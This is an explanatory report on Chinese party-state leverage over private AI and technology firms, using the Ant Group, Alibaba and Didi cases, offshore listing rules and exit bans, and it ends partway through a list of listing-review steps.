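# Chinese state and Party leverage over private AI firms since the 2020–2022 platform crackdown

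## How the Chinese state and Party can act on a private technology firm

Private companies build China's best-known AI models, including DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao. The Chinese Communist Party directs the country's government, and "party-state" refers to the two as one system of authority. The party-state can change a private firm's decisions in many ways. It can fine the firm, hold up its share sale, take a small stake with special rights, or stop its chief executive at the border. "Leverage" refers to all such powers, including those that officials have but do not use.

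Much of this leverage became visible during the platform crackdown, a series of investigations, fines and new rules between late 2020 and 2022. The crackdown targeted platform companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and the ride-hailing company Didi, whose online services connect large numbers of users, sellers or drivers.

In *Party-state capitalism in China*, the political scientists Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai argue that "state capitalism" no longer describes the system behind these actions. Under state capitalism, the state acts mainly as an owner and investor alongside private firms. Under what they call party-state capitalism, the Party puts its political survival before development, and it also uses its power to discipline private capital and expects entrepreneurs to follow its line. Rithmire and co-authors (2020) had earlier identified three signs of the change: the party-state's encroachment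 on markets, a blending of state and private ownership, and politicised dealings with foreign business. If they are right, who owns a Chinese company's shares is a poor guide to how free the company is.

### Who acts

The Party leadership under Xi Jinping sets the direction, often in general terms. In December 2020, for example, officials began to speak of the "disorderly expansion of capital". The phrase had no legal definition, but agencies could see which firms it meant. Angela Zhang, a legal scholar who studies Chinese regulation, told The Wire China that agencies had gone easy on the platforms for years to avoid contradicting the leadership. Once the leadership signalled a campaign in late 2020, she said, they erred on the side of doing too much, with few checks to restrain them. Firms therefore have to follow the leadership's political signals as well as the rules.

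The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and data. Its parent is a Party body, the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (Horsley, *Provisions on Procedures for Administrative Law Enforcement by Cyberspace Departments*, 2022). During the crackdown, the CAC grew from a manager of internet content into the main regulator of data, cybersecurity and algorithms, according to the Carnegie Endowment's history of Chinese AI policy. AI developers file their generative services with the CAC. They filed 64 services in 2023 and 238 in 2024.

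The market regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, enforces antitrust law. It was created in 2018 and took over antitrust work that three agencies had shared. In early 2021 it had about 40 antitrust staff. The central bank and the banking regulator supervise payments and lending, and the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) oversees share sales at home and, since 2023, abroad.

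The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, also houses the security review of foreign investment. In April 2026 it ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI start-up. The Ministry of Commerce runs export controls. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, describes meetings the ministry led with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting foreign use of their most advanced models. NDRC officials also attended.

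Provincial and city governments are closer to the firms and usually want them to succeed. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) sums up the official approach with the slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. Local governments compete to attract talent and invest in favoured industries, and they offer subsidies and research parks. They can also restrict the firms they support. According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials in Zhejiang province reportedly screen investors before allowing them to meet DeepSeek's managers.

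### Law, summonses and restrictions on people

A formal penalty normally requires an investigation and a legal basis, and it produces a written decision. Chinese regulators also have a quicker tool, the "interview" (*yuetan*), in which they summon a company's representatives. The CAC's *Provisions on the Interview of Entities Providing Internet News Information Services* (China Justice Observer, 2015) set out a procedure for news sites. Officials meet the person in charge and give a warning, point out problems or order rectification, in which the firm makes changes under supervision to satisfy its regulator. Later procedural rules allow officials to hold an interview before deciding on a penalty (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2017).

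The interview has force because the company knows that a fine or a suspended app may follow, and it has a chance to comply first. Summonses are also far more common than fines. According to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026), local CAC branches summoned representatives of 5,811 websites and platforms in 2025, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators. These totals cover sites of every kind, so they don't measure the pressure on large AI developers. But MLex also reported that the CAC had local offices summon representatives of two ByteDance apps and an AI website over missing labels on AI-generated content. The regulator ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible.

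Restrictions on individuals go further, because an executive cannot treat them as a business expense. The most important is the exit ban, an order that stops a person from leaving China. The general law on exit and entry already let central authorities bar a citizen from leaving if the departure might endanger national security or interests. State Council Order No. 841, in force since 15 September 2026, added a ground that closely fits technology companies. The commerce ministry and other central departments may bar a citizen who "violates export control, technology import-export administration, or other regulations" in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

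Specialists disagree about how broadly to read State Council Order No. 841. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read it narrowly in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*. They say that there must be a violation and that officials may not bar someone from leaving the country solely because of an occupation or employer. *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), by the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC, treats the regulation as a clear basis for bans on security grounds even where nobody has broken a specific export rule. It mentions the exit ban that Chinese authorities reportedly placed on Manus's chief executive in March 2026. The wording supports the lawyers on the need for a violation, but "other regulations" is an open category. Officials must also give the person written reasons and explain how to seek redress, unless doing so might affect national security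 or a criminal investigation, an exception that could easily apply in a dispute over AI.

Reported practice already goes beyond the narrow reading. 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), published by the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, relayed Bloomberg's account that some leading AI staff at firms including Alibaba and DeepSeek need official approval before they travel abroad. By September 2026 the requirement extended to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives. It applies to people because of the work they do, and no violation is needed. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders will learn how China applies the new powers only from actual cases.

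Together, these tools make it hard for a firm to delay complying. If a regulator dislikes a start-up's plan to sell itself to a foreign buyer, for example, officials can summon the founders and ask them to drop the plan. If the founders refuse, officials can open an export-control investigation and keep them in the country while it runs. The founders may well give in at the first meeting, and then there is no public decision to appeal or count.

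### The offshore holding structure

China restricts foreign ownership in sectors such as the internet and telecommunications, but for two decades the largest pools of venture capital were in dollars. In 2000 the web portal Sina used a two-layer corporate structure to get around the restrictions and list in the United States. Alibaba, Tencent and many other Chinese technology firms have since done the same.

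A hypothetical Beijing start-up might have two layers. The lower layer is a Chinese operating company, owned on paper by the founder, that employs the engineers, holds the licences and earns the revenue. The upper layer is a Cayman Islands holding company owned by the founder and foreign funds. The Cayman company sets up a subsidiary in China, which signs contracts with the operating company that pass control and profits upward. If the Cayman company later lists in New York or Hong Kong, the public can buy its shares, but foreign investors still own no shares in the operating company. Lawyers call this contract-based structure a variable interest entity, or VIE. Where a sector is open to foreigners, the Cayman company can own the operating company directly.

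Everything of value in the example is in the lower layer, under Chinese jurisdiction. If the CAC removes the start-up's app from stores, the Cayman shares fall, wherever they trade. The contracts also depend on official tolerance. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright notes that China's highest court once upheld an investment agreement involving a VIE but did not rule on whether the structure was legitimate.

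Regulators also have leverage over firms that want to list abroad. Under China's 2021 list of sectors with foreign-investment limits, a company in a sector closed to foreigners needs its regulator's consent to list abroad, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. Since 31 March 2023 the requirement has been much broader. Firms planning to list in New York or Hong Kong must file with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) and obtain approval from other relevant regulators, according to Kitco's *China's new rules for offshore listings spark concern about lengthy approval process* (2023).

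The CSRC can use this process to steer companies away from VIEs without banning them. Only 28 of the 470 filings it had cleared by mid-April 2026 involved VIEs, according to Caixin's *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (2026). Those took 475 days, compared with 252 and 190 for other structures. The regulator denied imposing a blanket ban, but by then it had approved just one VIE listing that year. Unwinding a VIE delays a share sale by six to twelve months and can trigger taxes. Caixin's *China's Scrutiny of Offshore Listing Structure Clouds AI Firms' IPO Paths* (2026) reported that the AI start-up StepFun had nonetheless turned its main Chinese entity into a joint-stock company in early April, apparently to list directly. Its rival Moonshot AI, which had raised more than $2.2 billion offshore, was still deciding.

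This leverage is strongest over a firm whose investors expect to sell their shares on a foreign exchange. It matters less to a company that doesn't need outside investors, such as DeepSeek in its first years, when its founder's hedge fund financed it.

### AGI bets and the firms that could make them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. An AGI bet commits large amounts of money, computing power and staff to building AGI before the returns are known. Ordinary AI spending is easier to justify because a company that buys chips to serve paying customers can estimate its revenue.

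Published accounts rarely separate state pressure from commercial motives for investing in AI. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reported that Alibaba's capital expenditure, its spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, reached 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, up 60% on a year earlier. But its AI cloud and computing services brought in nearly 61 billion yuan in the same quarter, so there are already customers for much of the new equipment. The spending figure, which excludes researchers' pay, shows how much a company disciplined by the state is willing to invest, but it is weaker evidence of why.

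Eight private firms matter most here. Alibaba (online shopping and cloud computing), Tencent (messaging and games) and ByteDance (short video) are platform companies that build their own models. The other five are start-ups, which WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) profiles from Chinese corporate records:

- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023.
- Moonshot AI, in Beijing, dates from 2023, and its founder is the computer scientist Yang Zhilin.
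- StepFun, in Shanghai, also dates from 2023 and has financial backing from the city.
- MiniMax, in Shanghai, dates from 2021 and trades in Hong Kong.
- Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019 and trades in Hong Kong.

Tencent has invested in all five start-ups and Alibaba in three, so pressure on a platform company can also affect the start-ups it helps to finance.

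### Timeline, October 2020 to late 2026

- 24 October 2020: Jack Ma, founder of Alibaba and Ant Group, criticises financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai.
- 3 November 2020: The Shanghai exchange suspends Ant's share sale two days before trading.
- 10 April 2021: The market regulator fines Alibaba $2.8 billion.
- 30 April 2021: A state-backed investor takes 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary.
- 2 July 2021: The CAC opens an investigation of Didi, days after its New York listing.
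- 21 July 2022: The CAC fines Didi.
- October 2022: The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China.
- November 2022: The American company OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- January 2023: Ma gives up control of Ant.
- July 2023: The CAC, the NDRC and other agencies issue rules on generative AI, softer than the April draft.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1.
- 17 February 2025: Xi meets private business leaders, including Ma.
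- January 2026: Zhipu and MiniMax list in Hong Kong.
- April 2026: The NDRC orders Meta to undo its purchase of Manus.
- 1 July 2026: A regulation on outbound investment takes effect, which the law firm Reed Smith (2026) describes as a framework for supervising the whole process.
- 15 September 2026: The new exit rules take effect.
- 16 October 2026: Two ministries propose export controls on 23 AI technologies, as Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reported.

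The Carnegie Endowment sees a cycle in much of this history, in which leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind. Some observers think the party-state's wariness of powerful private firms deters those firms from betting on AGI. Others think the party-state eases its constraints when the economy weakens or foreign rivals pull ahead, which lets firms make those bets.

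## Ant Group: a share sale stopped two days before trading

Ant Group runs Alipay, one of China's two main mobile payment apps. The service began in 2004 as the payment arm of Jack Ma's Alibaba, which still owns about a third of Ant. By June 2020 Alipay had 711 million monthly users and had handled 118 trillion yuan of payments within China over the previous year, according to Caixin's *Ant's IPO Filings Reveal Scope and Momentum of Payment Giant's Business* (2020). Ant made a profit of 21.2 billion yuan in the first half of 2020, more than ten times as much as a year earlier.

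Ant attracted users through its payments service, but lending was its biggest source of revenue. Alipay customers could borrow through Huabei, a credit line for everyday purchases, or Jiebei, which made larger short-term loans. About 500 million people took out these loans in the year to June 2020, according to BloombergQuint's *Why China Changed the Rules on Jack Ma's Ant Group*, and lending brought in about 40% of Ant's revenue.

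Ant planned to list in both Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 and raise $34.5 billion, a world record. About half was to come from Hong Kong, where it offered 1.67 billion shares at HK$80 each. In the Hong Kong prospectus, Ant Group's chairman told investors that the company was "not a financial institution" but a technology company that helped banks reach customers. The distinction was worth a great deal of money because technology companies, unlike banks, do not have to hold capital against their loans.

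### From the speech to the suspension

On 24 October 2020, the day after Ant set its share price, Ma spoke at a finance conference in Shanghai. In the translation published by the blog Interconnected, he compared the Basel Accords, the international rules on bank capital and risk, to a seniors' club that treated the diseases of ageing financial systems. China's problem, he said, was that it hardly had a financial system yet. He accused banks of a "pawnshop mentality" for lending against collateral, and wanted lenders to judge borrowers by data instead, as Ant did. He also complained that many regulators around the world had removed the risk to their own departments but left the whole economy at risk.

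A week later Vice-Premier Liu He chaired a meeting of the government's financial stability committee, which called for proper supervision alongside innovation. Many observers took this as a reply to Ma, according to Caixin's *Ahead of Ant Group's Record IPO, China Tightens Online Microlending Rules* (2020). On Monday 2 November the central bank and three other financial regulators summoned Ma, Ant's chairman Eric Jing and its chief executive Simon Hu. The same day, the central bank and the banking regulator published draft rules for online lenders.

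The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing on 3 November. Its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) said Ant might no longer meet the conditions for listing or disclosure because regulators had interviewed the three men and the regulatory environment for financial technology had changed. Ant suspended the Hong Kong sale within hours and later refunded investors.

Regulators stopped the largest share sale in history without first finding that Ant had done anything wrong. Neither ground for the suspension was a breach of the law, since a regulatory interview carries no penalty and the lending rules were only a draft, with a month for public comment and a three-year transition period. The Shanghai Stock Exchange did have an argument about protecting investors, who had ordered shares at a price set under the old rules. It noted in its *Q&A on the Suspension of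 IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* that the changes could significantly affect Ant's structure and profits.

### The risk in a 100-yuan loan

The draft rules concerned joint loans, in which an online lender finds the customer and a bank supplies much of the money. At the end of June 2020, customers owed 1.73 trillion yuan in consumer credit arranged through Ant's platforms. About 98% of it had been either underwritten by partner institutions or packaged by Ant and sold to investors. Caixin reported that some online lenders supplied as little as 1% to 5% of the money for their joint loans.

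Suppose a customer borrows 100 yuan through Jiebei, with 2 yuan from Ant and 98 from a bank. Ant finds the borrower, assesses the risk and earns a fee. If the borrower repays nothing, the bank loses 98 yuan and Ant loses 2. With 30 yuan to lend, Ant can fund its share of fifteen such loans, which total 1,500 yuan.

The draft required the online lender to fund at least 30% of each joint loan. Ant would have to put 30 yuan into a 100-yuan loan, up from 2, and the bank would put in the other 70. Ant would lose fifteen times as much if the borrower defaulted, and 30 yuan would cover its share of one loan instead of fifteen.

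Ant could have borrowed most of the 30 yuan. The draft let a lender borrow up to the value of its net assets from banks and shareholders, and raise up to four times its net assets by issuing bonds or selling securitised loans. At both limits, a lender with 5 yuan of capital could borrow 25 yuan, so Ant would have needed at least 5 yuan of its own capital for the 100-yuan loan.

Regulators had reason to worry about the old arrangement. Ant earned more by arranging more loans while banks carried most of the losses, so it had an incentive to keep lending as borrowers became riskier. Many banks also relied on Ant's credit assessments, so a flaw in its model could have hurt them all at once. Ma argued that lenders with rich data could control risk better than banks that asked for collateral. The 30% rule still allowed lending based on data, but it made the company that assessed the borrower bear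 more of the loss when its assessment was wrong.

The banking regulator adopted the 30% minimum in February 2021, and it took effect on 1 January 2022. Bloomberg's *China Imposes Further Caps on Online Lending Amid Clampdown* reported two further limits on banks. Joint loans with internet platforms could make up no more than half of a bank's outstanding loans, and those with any one platform could not exceed 25% of the bank's core capital.

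### Rectification, 2020 to 2023

The four regulators summoned Ant again on 26 December 2020. The People's Bank of China's *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks* lists their criticisms, which went well beyond lending. The regulators accused Ant of poor governance, defying compliance requirements, using its market position to exclude rivals, and regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging a business so that it falls under the lightest rules.

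After a third summons, on 12 April 2021, Ant and the regulators announced a rectification plan. Ant would apply to become a financial holding company, which would put all its financial businesses under the central bank's supervision. It would also separate Huabei and Jiebei from Alipay, shrink Yu'e Bao, its huge money-market fund, and bring its credit data under the rules for personal credit reporting. Caixin's *In Depth* (2021) interpreted this as a concession to Ant, because the plan suggested that Ant might get its own credit-reporting licence, which was coveted.

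The new structure needed far more capital. Caixin calculated that the holding company would need another 15 billion yuan to continue at its existing size. Lending would move into a consumer finance company, which had to hold capital equal to at least 10% of its risk assets. To keep 1.8 trillion yuan of joint loans going, this company would have to fund 30% of them, or 540 billion yuan. That would require at least 54 billion yuan of capital, and the company had 8 billion.

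Some of the new capital came from the state. According to TechNode's *Jack Ma gives up control of Ant Group* (2023), regulators approved a $1.5 billion capital plan for Ant's consumer finance company on 30 December 2022. The plan made a firm owned by the Hangzhou city government the company's second-largest shareholder.

Ma gave up control of Ant itself a week later. He had controlled it without owning most of its shares, through two partnerships that together held 53.46% of them and had the same managing company. Ma owned 34% of that company, and an agreement with its other owners let him decide how the partnerships voted. He and the other owners ended the agreement in January 2023, as Alibaba's *Ant Group Announced Changes to Major Shareholders' Voting Structure* (2023) explains. Each partnership now has its own managing company, with five equal owners.

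Ma is one of five owners behind the partnership that holds 31.04% of Ant. Global Times' *Ant Group optimizes corporate structure as Jack Ma's voting share drops* put his voting power at a fifth of that, or 6.208%. This may overstate his influence, since he cannot direct the partnership's votes alone. The restructuring did not change his economic interest, and it left no shareholder in control of the company. Ant presented it as a way to align votes with economic interests.

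On 7 July 2023 regulators fined Ant and its affiliates 7.123 billion yuan ($984 million), including confiscated income. The violations involved corporate governance, consumer protection, payments, anti-money-laundering duties and sales of investment funds, according to Caixin's *Ant Group Hit With $984 Million Fine as Years-Long Overhaul Wraps Up* (2023). The fine was less than the 9.6 billion yuan Ant had earned in a single quarter, Fortune (2023) noted. Hong Kong Free Press reported in *China's Ant Group fined almost US$1 billion* (2023) that regulators also announced they had moved from rectifying the platforms' financial businesses to "normalised supervision".

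### The Alibaba antitrust fine

Regulators investigated Alibaba at the same time as Ant, but for different conduct. Antitrust officials raided Alibaba on 24 December 2020, two days before Ant's second summons. On 10 April 2021, two days before Ant's third summons, the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.228 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for stopping merchants on its sites from selling or running promotions on rival sites.

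The South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owned, reported in *Alibaba antitrust investigation* that the law allowed a fine of between 1% and 10% of annual sales. The regulator chose 4% of Alibaba's 2019 sales in China, which were 455.712 billion yuan. The allowed range on those sales was about 4.6 billion to 45.6 billion yuan. The actual fine was still three times the previous Chinese antitrust record, a 2015 fine against the American chipmaker Qualcomm.

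Alibaba waived its right to a hearing and said it accepted the penalty "with sincerity". Its executives expected no material effect on the e-commerce business, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*. The regulator also issued a 16-point guidance document, translated in Pekingnology's *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba*. Alibaba had to submit a rectification plan within three weeks and a compliance report every year for three years. Pekingnology expected the reports to open a regular channel between Alibaba and the regulator, which could possibly bring more informal guidance.

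In its decision, the regulator cited Alibaba's 62% share of the value of goods sold online in 2019 to show that the company dominated online retail. It also cited Alibaba's money, cloud computing capacity and "advanced artificial intelligence technology", and found that these resources strengthened the company's market power. The regulator didn't penalise Alibaba for having them, but if a platform company builds a large computing business, as Alibaba has since done for AI, antitrust officials could use that business as evidence in a later case.

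### Prudential and political explanations

The prudential explanation is that regulators acted to protect the financial system and investors. Much of the evidence for it predates Ma's speech. Controlling financial risk had been an official priority since late 2017, and in mid-2020 the central bank asked banks for data on their lending through Ant. The rules on financial holding companies came out in September 2020, and Euromoney's *Are new People's Bank of China rules an anti-Ant thing?* called them long overdue but their timing curious.

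The demands on Ant were also detailed and financial. Pekingnology's *Detailed breakdown of PBoC deputy governor's Q&A on Ant Group* called them "too technical to be persecution". Regulators made similar demands of competitors, including the finance arms of Tencent and the online retailer JD.com. Chandler and McGregor (2020), in *Jack Ma's stalled IPO is about more than Beijing saving face*, disputed the common view that the leadership simply wanted to remind Ma who was in charge.

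The evidence for the political explanation is the timing and the accounts of unnamed officials. In November 2020 The Wall Street Journal, citing Chinese officials with knowledge of the matter, reported that Xi Jinping had personally decided to stop the sale after Ma's speech. finews.asia relayed the report in *China's Xi Behind Ant's Failed IPO*. According to Naju-seok's *Even the Supreme Leader Feels Displeased with Ma Yun*, the Journal's report left unclear whether Xi or someone else had first proposed the idea.

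In February 2021 the Journal reported a second political motive. Officials had reportedly found that members of powerful families stood to profit from the listing through layers of investment firms. One investor was Boyu Capital, a private-equity firm co-founded by the grandson of former leader Jiang Zemin. Xi had purged many of Jiang's allies. Another investor had links to the son-in-law of Jia Qinglin, a former member of the Party's top leadership body, according to The Hindu's *'Political links' led to China blocking Jack Ma's record IPO*.

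The Standard, again citing the Journal, reported that the ownership investigation began before Ma spoke. If so, the listing was already in some trouble before the speech on 24 October. Boyu's involvement was publicly known. Euromoney's *Spinning Ant's IPO* noted that the firm had played a key role in Ant's $14 billion fundraising in 2018. Officials may have learned more about how investors held their stakes than about who some of them were.

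Concern about financial risk explains well what regulators demanded, and they would probably have introduced some version of the lending rules without Ma's speech. It explains less well why they let Ant set a price and take investors' orders before stepping in. The speech and the reported order from Xi are more convincing explanations for that timing, although no named official has confirmed the order. The central bank's explanation in December combined both motives, starting with the Party leadership's call to prevent the "disorderly expansion of capital" and then turning to capital adequacy and licences.

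### What it cost, and what other firms could learn

The fines were the smaller part of the cost to Ant, which also lost a $34.5 billion fundraising. In 2021 an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence expected its valuation to fall below 700 billion yuan, from 2.1 trillion when it planned to list. That forecast implied a loss of more than 1.4 trillion yuan, about 200 times the 2023 fine. Ant had no listing plans when Ma gave up control, and in December 2024 it again said it had no immediate plans to list.

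Ma stayed out of public view from late October 2020 until January 2021, when he appeared in a video about rural philanthropy. In December 2024 he gave a speech to Ant's staff about the opportunities in AI. Fortune's *Jack Ma pushes AI drive in rare speech since Ant crackdown* (2024) described it as a rare appearance. Two months later he attended Xi's meeting with business leaders. Ant reported research and development spending of 23.45 billion yuan for 2024, up 10.7% and more than three times its fine. The spending focused on AI applications for payments, health and finance, which are a much safer investment than an attempt to build AGI.

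Among other companies, the effect was clearest at JD.com's finance arm, then called JD Digits, which had applied in September 2020 to raise about 20.4 billion yuan in Shanghai. Its prospectus showed that its online lending would not meet the new draft rules, according to Caixin's *JD.com's Fintech Unit May Stumble Before IPO* (2020), and an investment banker predicted that the company would be "greatly affected". By April 2021 it had withdrawn the application and was planning its own financial holding company.

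Bankers and analysts, not founders, described these effects to the press, and they spoke mainly about capital rules and valuations. Those rules wouldn't apply to an AI developer, which makes no consumer loans. Its founder might still worry about criticising regulators just before a listing, but JD's withdrawal is weak evidence of that fear, because the lending rules alone gave the company a good reason to pull out. Ma had described the fear himself in his Shanghai speech, with a story about an ancient general who chained his warships together and lost them all to fire. He said nobody in China dared to think about building a bigger ship for a thousand years afterwards.

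## Didi: a data-security investigation after a New York listing

Chinese authorities acted against Didi, the country's largest ride-hailing company, two days after investors bought its shares. Ant's investors had received their money back because regulators stopped its listing before trading began.

Cheng Wei, a former Alibaba executive, founded Didi in 2012. According to *How Didi's data debacle doomed China's love affair with Wall Street* (Chandler, McGregor and Barrett, 2021), the company had 493 million annual users by 2021 and handled 88% of China's ride-hailing trips. It lost $1.6 billion in 2020. A listing would let long-standing investors such as SoftBank, Uber and Tencent sell some of their shares.

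### From the reported warning to the fine

Unnamed people told The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times that CAC officials questioned the security of Didi's network and the sensitivity of its map data in the weeks before the listing. The officials reportedly suggested that Didi delay the share sale and review its security first. Didi said it never received an explicit warning. A person close to the company told the Journal that Didi went ahead because investors were pressing for a big payout, according to Euronews (2021). Senior managers also had $3 billion in recently granted stock options. The CAC had no legal power over foreign listings at the time and had never stopped one.

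Didi listed in New York on 30 June 2021, raising $4.4 billion at a valuation of almost $70 billion. It was the largest overseas listing by a Chinese company since Alibaba's in 2014. On 2 July the CAC's Cybersecurity Review Office announced a review and stopped Didi from registering new users. Two days later the CAC ordered app stores to remove the main app, and by 9 July its orders covered 26 Didi apps. Existing users could still book rides.

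The legal basis for the review was uncertain. The rules then in force dealt mainly with purchases of network equipment and services by operators of critical infrastructure, as DigiChina's *CAC Announces ‘Cybersecurity Review’ of Ride-Hailing Giant Didi, Just After Its IPO* (2021) explained. The rules normally limited a review to 45 days, but Didi waited more than a year for a decision.

In December 2021 Didi's board authorised the company to leave the New York exchange. Its plan to move to Hong Kong stalled in March 2022 after the CAC reportedly told executives that their security measures still fell short. Didi then asked shareholders to approve the delisting and said it would not list elsewhere first, "in order to better cooperate with the cybersecurity review" (DiDi Global, *DiDi to Hold Extraordinary General Meeting on May 23, 2022*, 2022).

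More than 95% of votes cast were in favour of delisting, according to Hedge Fund Alpha. Didi had told shareholders that it needed to delist to get the approvals it needed to resume normal business in China, so the vote is weak evidence of what they would have chosen without that pressure. The shares left New York in June 2022 and have since traded over the counter, through dealers instead of an exchange. No Chinese authority published an order to delist.

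On 21 July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), and Cheng and the company's president, Liu Qing, 1 million yuan each. Didi accepted the decision and continued its rectification, which included deleting some user data, explaining its data collection more clearly and training staff. The review office let it register new users again on 16 January 2023, as the wider campaign was ending, and its apps returned to stores that month.

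### What the CAC disclosed and what it withheld

Webster (2022), in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses*, translated the CAC's announcement and an official's answers to journalists. The official listed 16 violations in eight groups:

- Didi illegally collected 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums.
- It collected an excessive 8.3 billion records of clipboard contents and installed apps.
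- It collected 107 million facial-recognition records from passengers, along with excessive data on their ages, jobs, family relationships and home and work addresses.
- It collected 167 million precise locations, some of them while the app was running in the background.
- It collected excessive data on drivers' education and stored 57.8 million of their national identity numbers without encryption.
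- It analysed 54 billion records of where passengers intended to travel, as well as data on home cities and trips away, without clearly telling them.
- It repeatedly asked carpool passengers for phone permissions that the service didn't need.
- It failed to explain clearly why it processed 19 kinds of information, such as device data.

The official put the total at 64.7 billion records, 83% of them travel intentions. Facial data, precise locations and identity numbers, which the CAC singled out as sensitive, make up about 0.5%, or more than 330 million records.

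All of these are privacy violations. The CAC said its review had also found data processing that seriously affected national security, but it withheld the details on national-security grounds. It also accused Didi, without giving details, of refusing to follow regulators' clear requirements, "feigning compliance" and evading supervision. The CAC did not mention the listing, and Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina's *Unpacking the DiDi Decision* (2022), could not tell whether the accusation of evasion referred to Didi's data practices or to its rushed listing.

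The CAC also did not explain how it calculated the fine. Mingli Shi, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, linked it to the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 5% of annual turnover, far more than the cybersecurity and data-security laws allow. Shi objected that the CAC had applied the law retroactively, since the violations began in 2015 and the law took effect only in November 2021. The CAC said the violations had continued until the decision, which partly answers this objection. But outsiders had no way to check how much of the fine related to the months after the law took effect.

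The legal scholar Jamie Horsley contrasted this with the Alibaba case, in which the market regulator had published a detailed decision. Other companies could learn from that decision which sales practices to stop, but they could not tell from the Didi announcement which conduct had led to the fine, the app removals or the pressure to delist.

The CAC imposed the fine on Didi's Cayman Islands holding company. According to 張, 志賀 and 郭 (2022), lawyers at the Japanese firm Nishimura & Asahi, this was China's first penalty under the privacy law against an entity outside the country.

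### The fine and the larger losses

The fine was 4.6% of Didi's 2021 revenue of 173.8 billion yuan, close to the legal maximum. Didi could afford it, since it held 56.8 billion yuan in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2021, seven times the fine.

Didi's shareholders lost about 17 times the amount of the company's fine. The shares fell 5% on the day the CAC announced its review and another 25% on the next trading day, after the order to remove the app. Together the two falls erased 29% of the company's value, or roughly $20 billion out of about $70 billion. Cheng owned 6.5% of the company, so his stake lost around $1.3 billion in value, compared with his personal fine of about $148,000.

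By 24 March 2026 Didi was worth $18.3 billion, according to BamSEC's *DiDi Global Inc*. It had lost about $50 billion in value since the listing, some 40 times the fine, but the CAC did not cause all of that loss. Chinese technology shares had already been falling since February 2021, and Didi later faced pandemic restrictions and losses abroad. The fall in the first week of July 2021 is better evidence of the investigation's effect because it closely followed the CAC's announcements.

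The ban on new users also hurt the business. Revenue from Didi's Chinese ride services was 15% lower in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier. Annual revenue from these services then fell from 160.5 billion yuan in 2021 to 125.9 billion in 2022, a drop more than four times the fine. Momentum Asia attributed the drop to COVID-19 restrictions and the suspension of app downloads, and the annual figures cannot separate their effects.

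Didi's sales recovered once it could register users again, and revenue reached 226.7 billion yuan in 2025, according to Quartr's *DiDi Global (DIDI) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). But its standing with public investors did not recover in the same way. In its annual report for 2025 (*Form 20-F*), DiDi Global still could not assure shareholders that it would return to a major exchange. It also set aside 5.3 billion yuan that year for a shareholder class action, about two-thirds as much as the fine, according to KrASIA's *Didi’s core business remains strong as global expansion pressures earnings*.

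### A new route to foreign capital

The CAC soon gave itself the formal role in foreign listings that it had lacked when Didi went to New York. It published draft rules in July 2021, and the final version took effect on 15 February 2022. *Cybersecurity Review Measures (Revised)*, translated by Creemers and Webster (2022), requires an online platform that holds the personal information of more than one million users to apply for a cybersecurity review before it lists abroad. Didi had almost 500 million users. Reviewers consider, among other risks, whether a listing could let a foreign government influence, control or maliciously use the company's data. Agencies can also start a review of a smaller company if they think its data processing may affect national security.

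It was unclear at first whether listing in Hong Kong counted as listing abroad. The CAC later posted assessments on its website in which experts said Hong Kong listings were also subject to security review, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s foreign listing regulations that mandate cybersecurity reviews apply to Hong Kong*.

The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) added its filing system on 31 March 2023. Its *Interim Measures for the Administration of Overseas Securities Offering and Listing* (2023) cover a Cayman company if it meets two conditions. Its Chinese businesses must supply more than half of its revenue, profit, total assets or net assets. It must also do most of its business in China, have its main premises there, or have mostly Chinese or China-based senior managers. The CSRC looks at a company's substance over its legal form, so a founder cannot escape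 the rules simply by registering offshore.

A Beijing AI start-up with a Cayman holding company and two million users shows the difference. In early 2021 it could raise dollars from venture funds, apply to American regulators and list. Chinese officials could ask it to wait, but in practice companies like this listed in a regulatory grey area, as China Briefing's *New Rules to Facilitate Overseas IPOs for Chinese Companies* put it. Since March 2023 the start-up has had to go through these steps:

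1. It sends the CAC's review office its draft listing documents and an analysis of the possible effects on national security. The office has 10 working days to decide whether to review the company.
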